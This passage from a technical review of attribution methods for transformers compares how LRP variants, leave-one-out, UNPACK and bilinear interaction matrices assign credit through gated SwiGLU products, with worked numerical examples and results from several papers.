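| Attention weights frozen | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, freezing the attention weights more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out. You et al. blame the lower agreement without freezing on AttnLRP's softmax rule. But freezing the weights also removes the halving in attention, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. When they froze the weights in one layer at a time, the gains were largest in the middle and later layers.

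The experiments concern attention, and BERT's feed-forward layers have no gate, so none of this tests SwiGLU. The argument about grouping applies to any chain of products, but nobody seems to have measured how grouping affects attribution scores in a gated language model.

The IMDb results also cast doubt on leave-one-out as the reference. Both LRP methods ranked tokens for cumulative removal much better than leave-one-out did, probably because a long review repeats the same opinion many times, so removing any one word changes little.

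Edin and colleagues illustrate this with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill. The prisoner still dies if one soldier is stopped, so leave-one-out attributes the death to neither. A product has the opposite problem. Removing either factor removes the whole product, so leave-one-out attributes all of it to each factor. Edin and colleagues conclude that whether to estimate individual or joint effects depends on the causal question. If an intervention would change several interacting parts at once, the joint effect is the relevant one.

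### Components that feed only one branch

Suppose an attention head supplies all of a neuron's gate value of 3 and none of its up value of 5. Without the head, the neuron's output falls from 15 to 0. The ordinary gradient gives the head the correct score of 15 when the branches are linear, but the half-rule gives it 7.5.

Edin and colleagues admit that division by two is too coarse for single components, and this is the extreme case of that weakness. They reply that an approximate correction is better than none, since removing it made their method less faithful. But the experiment they cite scored input tokens, not components. They chose tokens because scoring them takes less computation, and they expect the gains to carry over to components. That is plausible but untested, and the objection is weaker for tokens because a token's vector feeds both branches of the first gated layer directly.

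The exact correction for a single component is easy to derive when both branches are linear. Let component $c$ supply $g_c$ of the gate value $g$ and $u_c$ of the up value $u$. Removing it lowers the product by

$$gu - (g-g_c)(u-u_c) = g_c\,u + g\,u_c - g_c\,u_c$$

The first two terms are the ordinary gradient estimate. The last term is the component's interaction with itself, which the gradient counts twice.

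This term is zero for a component that feeds only one branch. It equals the whole product for a component that supplies both branches entirely, and in that case halving is correct. Most components of a large model probably supply only a small part of each branch, so the ordinary gradient should predict the effect of removing them better than the half-rule.

Subtracting $g_c u_c$ from each removal estimate would make it exact for one product, but the estimates would no longer add up to the output. The subtraction would also require computing every component's contribution to both branches of every neuron, which is much more work than one backward pass.

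### Is completeness the right requirement?

In Layer-wise Target Propagation, Jantsch and colleagues treat completeness as a by-product of weights that sum to one, not as an axiom. They give it up in the softmax to get a more stable gradient, and their token rankings were still the best in their comparison.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it relies on a spurious feature. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. The theorem shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens in trained models. The paper recommends defining the question precisely and then, where possible, answering it by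 running the model repeatedly on changed inputs.

Another problem is deciding which output the scores should add up to. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so raw logits can contain an arbitrary offset. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found that this has a large effect on GPT-2, whose logits are typically around −100. When they used AttnLRP to explain the raw logit of the predicted word, the scores mostly explained the offset. The scores had a negative sum on 99.5% of examples, and the rankings passed a removal test only 6% of the time. They therefore subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary first, and AttnLRP then passed on 99% of sentences in their main test.

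Jantsch and colleagues point out that their scores also miss components that help the answer only by lowering competing logits, because the scores explain only the answer's logit.

Complete rules disagree even when the output is fixed and there is no gated product. LRP has a family of rules that weight positive contributions by $\alpha$ and negative ones by $\beta$, and conserve relevance whenever $\alpha - \beta = 1$. The earlier ReLU neuron has an output of 5, made up of 6 from $x_1$, −2 from $x_2$ and 1 from the bias. Its input $x_2$ scores 0 with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, but −5 with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the field as a "zoo of recipes" and tries to bring some order to it by deriving gradients and this family of rules from a two-player game. Its theorems cover ReLU networks and attention with frozen weights, so they don't show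 how to divide a gated product.

### One linear graph

Chen and colleagues object more broadly that different LRP rules give different scores, and they see no way to say what a score means or which rule is better. The claim about which rule is better seems too strong, because removal tests can compare rules for a particular use. But these tests can only show which rule best predicts the effect of removal, which doesn't give its scores a meaning beyond the test.

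Their alternative, UNPACK, starts from two facts about transformers. The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and both attention and ordinary feed-forward layers work like lookups. Each computes match scores, turns them into selection weights, and uses these weights to add up a set of values. In a feed-forward layer, a neuron's input is its match score, its activation is the selection weight, and its output weights are the value. With the selection weights frozen, the model becomes a graph of linear connections, and UNPACK passes credit backward through it:

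1. Each component starts with credit equal to its direct contribution to the target logit.
2. A feed-forward layer's credit divides among its neurons according to how much each one contributed to the output being explained.
3. Each neuron's credit passes to the earlier components that produced its input, in proportion to their contributions.
4. Attention works similarly, with one third of the credit each for queries, keys and values.
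5. The process repeats until all the credit reaches the input tokens.

Chen and colleagues tested the graph's scores for connections, whole paths and tokens. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the connection scores predicted how much damage cutting a component off from later layers would do, with average rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. The paths recovered most of the connections that earlier patching experiments had found in GPT-2. On a token-removal test with 300 sentences, UNPACK scored 0.085, compared with 0.066 for AttnLRP and 0.084 for Information Flow Routes, another method that traces contributions through the residual stream.

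The paper has no results for gated models, since neither GPT-2 nor Pythia has gated layers. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, only the match score depends on the input, because the value is a fixed vector of weights. In SwiGLU, both the gate and up branches depend on the input, so UNPACK would have to send credit through both and choose a weight for each, as the half-rule does. UNPACK already makes a similar choice in attention, where it splits credit into equal thirds.

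One result casts doubt on completeness as a goal. If a neuron receives contributions of 10 and −9, exact conservation divides each by their total, 1, so one unit of credit becomes 10 and −9. Over many layers, such numbers can grow without limit. UNPACK prevents this by setting a minimum size for the divisor. Here it would pass on about 0.66 and −0.59, losing most of the total. Chen and colleagues turned this safeguard off on 15 short prompts, so every step conserved credit exactly. The rankings then passed the removal test 53% of the time, about as often as random ones would. With the safeguard on, they always passed. A gradient version of the half-rule avoids most of these divisions, so it should be less vulnerable to this problem.

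Chen and colleagues also found that a component can contribute a lot to the output without mattering for the task. They compared prompts that require the model to choose between two names with similar prompts in which no name repeats. Components known to perform the task often dropped out of the graph when the task was absent. Components in the first layer received high credit on both kinds of prompt, much like a bias term. Their contributions were real parts of the total, but it took the second set of prompts to show that they didn't explain why the model chose one name over the other.

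### Reporting pairs instead of dividing them

A product of two linear branches is a sum of contributions from pairs of inputs. For the neuron with gate branch $2x_1 - x_2$ and up branch $x_1 + 3x_2$, the pairs at the point (2, 1) are:

| | $x_1$ supplies 2 to the up branch | $x_2$ supplies 3 to the up branch |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ supplies 4 to the gate branch | 8 | 12 |
| $x_2$ supplies −1 to the gate branch | −2 | −3 |

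The four entries add up to the output of 15, and all the earlier scores can be calculated from them. The Input×Gradient score of an input is its row total plus its column total, which is 20 + 6 = 26 for $x_1$. The half-rule gives half of that, or 13. The effect of removing $x_1$ alone is the same sum minus the entry that the row and column share, 26 − 8 = 18. The table doesn't require deciding how to split the 12 and the −2 between the inputs.

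Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, apply this idea to whole layers. They use a bilinear layer, which is SwiGLU without the SiLU. If $w$ and $v$ are a neuron's weights in the two branches, its output is

$$(w^\top x)(v^\top x) = x^\top (w v^\top)\, x$$

The matrix $wv^\top$ is the neuron's interaction matrix, with one entry for each pair of inputs. Stacking these matrices for all neurons gives a three-dimensional array, or tensor. To study one output of the layer, such as the direction that raises a particular logit, we add up the neurons' matrices, weighted by each neuron's effect on that output. The sum is a single matrix $Q$ for the whole layer, computed from the weights alone.

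The entries for $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_2, x_1)$ always appear together, so one can replace both with their average. For the example neuron, this gives

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2.5 \\ 2.5 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$, which are special directions in the input space, each with a number $\lambda_i$ called its eigenvalue. The output is then a sum of squares:

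$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2$$

In the example, the eigenvalues are about 3.04 and −4.04. At the point (2, 1), the first direction contributes 15.10 and the second −0.10. The directions don't interact, so removing one from the input changes the output by exactly its contribution. For one output of one bilinear layer, these scores add up to the output and also predict the effect of removing any direction. Scores for the original inputs can't do both. But the first direction is roughly $0.92x_1 + 0.38x_2$, a mixture of the two inputs, so getting a score for $x_1$ alone still requires dividing the credit between them.

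### What the interactions show

In image models trained on handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues found that the most important eigenvectors often look like recognisable parts of a digit. For the digit 5, two of them respond to the horizontal stroke at the top. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. They also showed that the eigenvectors affect the model's decisions by using them to build patterns that, when added to an image, made the model misread it as a 3.

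Pearce and colleagues take their main language example from a small transformer trained on children's stories. They use sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break activations into more interpretable features, and examine an output feature that is active on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Its interaction matrix works like an AND gate. Features for negation interact strongly with features that promote negative words, but neither kind interacts much with itself. The output feature needs both, so it reverses the sentiment only when a negation is present.

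Separate scores describe this badly, because they have to divide an effect that needs both features. The pair interaction shows the dependence directly.

The eigenvectors are less clear here than the pairs. Multiplying two features $a$ and $b$ gives

$$ab = \tfrac14(a+b)^2 - \tfrac14(a-b)^2$$

so an AND gate appears as two directions with opposite signs, each mixing both features. Pearce and colleagues found this pattern, with one large positive eigenvalue of 0.62 and one large negative eigenvalue of −0.66. These two directions alone predicted the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66, which rose to 0.76 for large activations. They chose this circuit because it was clear, so it isn't evidence that most circuits are this easy to read.

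In their broader, more representative test across three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most features with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. But the result depended on how long the sparse autoencoder had trained. In one model, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59 with 16 times more training, although the reconstruction error barely changed. The method also needs the autoencoder's features to choose which outputs to study in a deep model, so in practice it does depend on data.

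### The cost of dropping SiLU

Bilinear layers perform slightly worse than SwiGLU. With the same amount of data, Pearce and colleagues' six-layer bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for the SwiGLU version. The SwiGLU version needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear model's loss. With the same training time, the losses were almost equal, at 1.337 and 1.336. This fits Shazeer's original comparison, in which removing the activation function eliminated only part of the gain from gating.

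To close the gap, *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes an activation function meant to match SwiGLU's performance while keeping the weights as easy to analyse as those of a bilinear layer.

Interactions become harder to read with more layers, because pairs of inputs in one layer become groups of four after a second, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) uses bilinear attention as well, so that a whole transformer can be written in terms of polynomials, and stores the resulting tensors compactly. In principle, the polynomial form also avoids the grouping problem, because $(x\cdot x)\cdot y$ and $x\cdot(x\cdot y)$ are the same polynomial. But the method requires a different architecture from current language models.

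An existing SwiGLU model can't be analysed in this way directly, because SiLU isn't a polynomial. Pearce and colleagues instead tried to remove SiLU from the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. They wrote the gate as $z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$ and gradually lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0, where the sigmoid is always one half and the gate is linear. They did this over 120 million tokens of training, then trained on another 280 million to let the model adjust. At the end, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data with SiLU, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion takes fairly little training, but it produces a new model, and an explanation of the new model may not hold for the original.

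For a single prompt, we can keep the original model and freeze each sigmoid at its current value, as the identity rule does. The neuron is then bilinear, and its pair interactions are the earlier ones multiplied by the sigmoid. In the two-input example with SiLU on the gate branch, $x_1$ with itself contributes 7.62, $x_2$ with itself −2.86, and the two together 9.53, for a total of 14.29. These numbers add up without halving anything, but they hold only for that prompt and leave out how the inputs changed the sigmoid. They are also much harder to read through than separate scores, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs.
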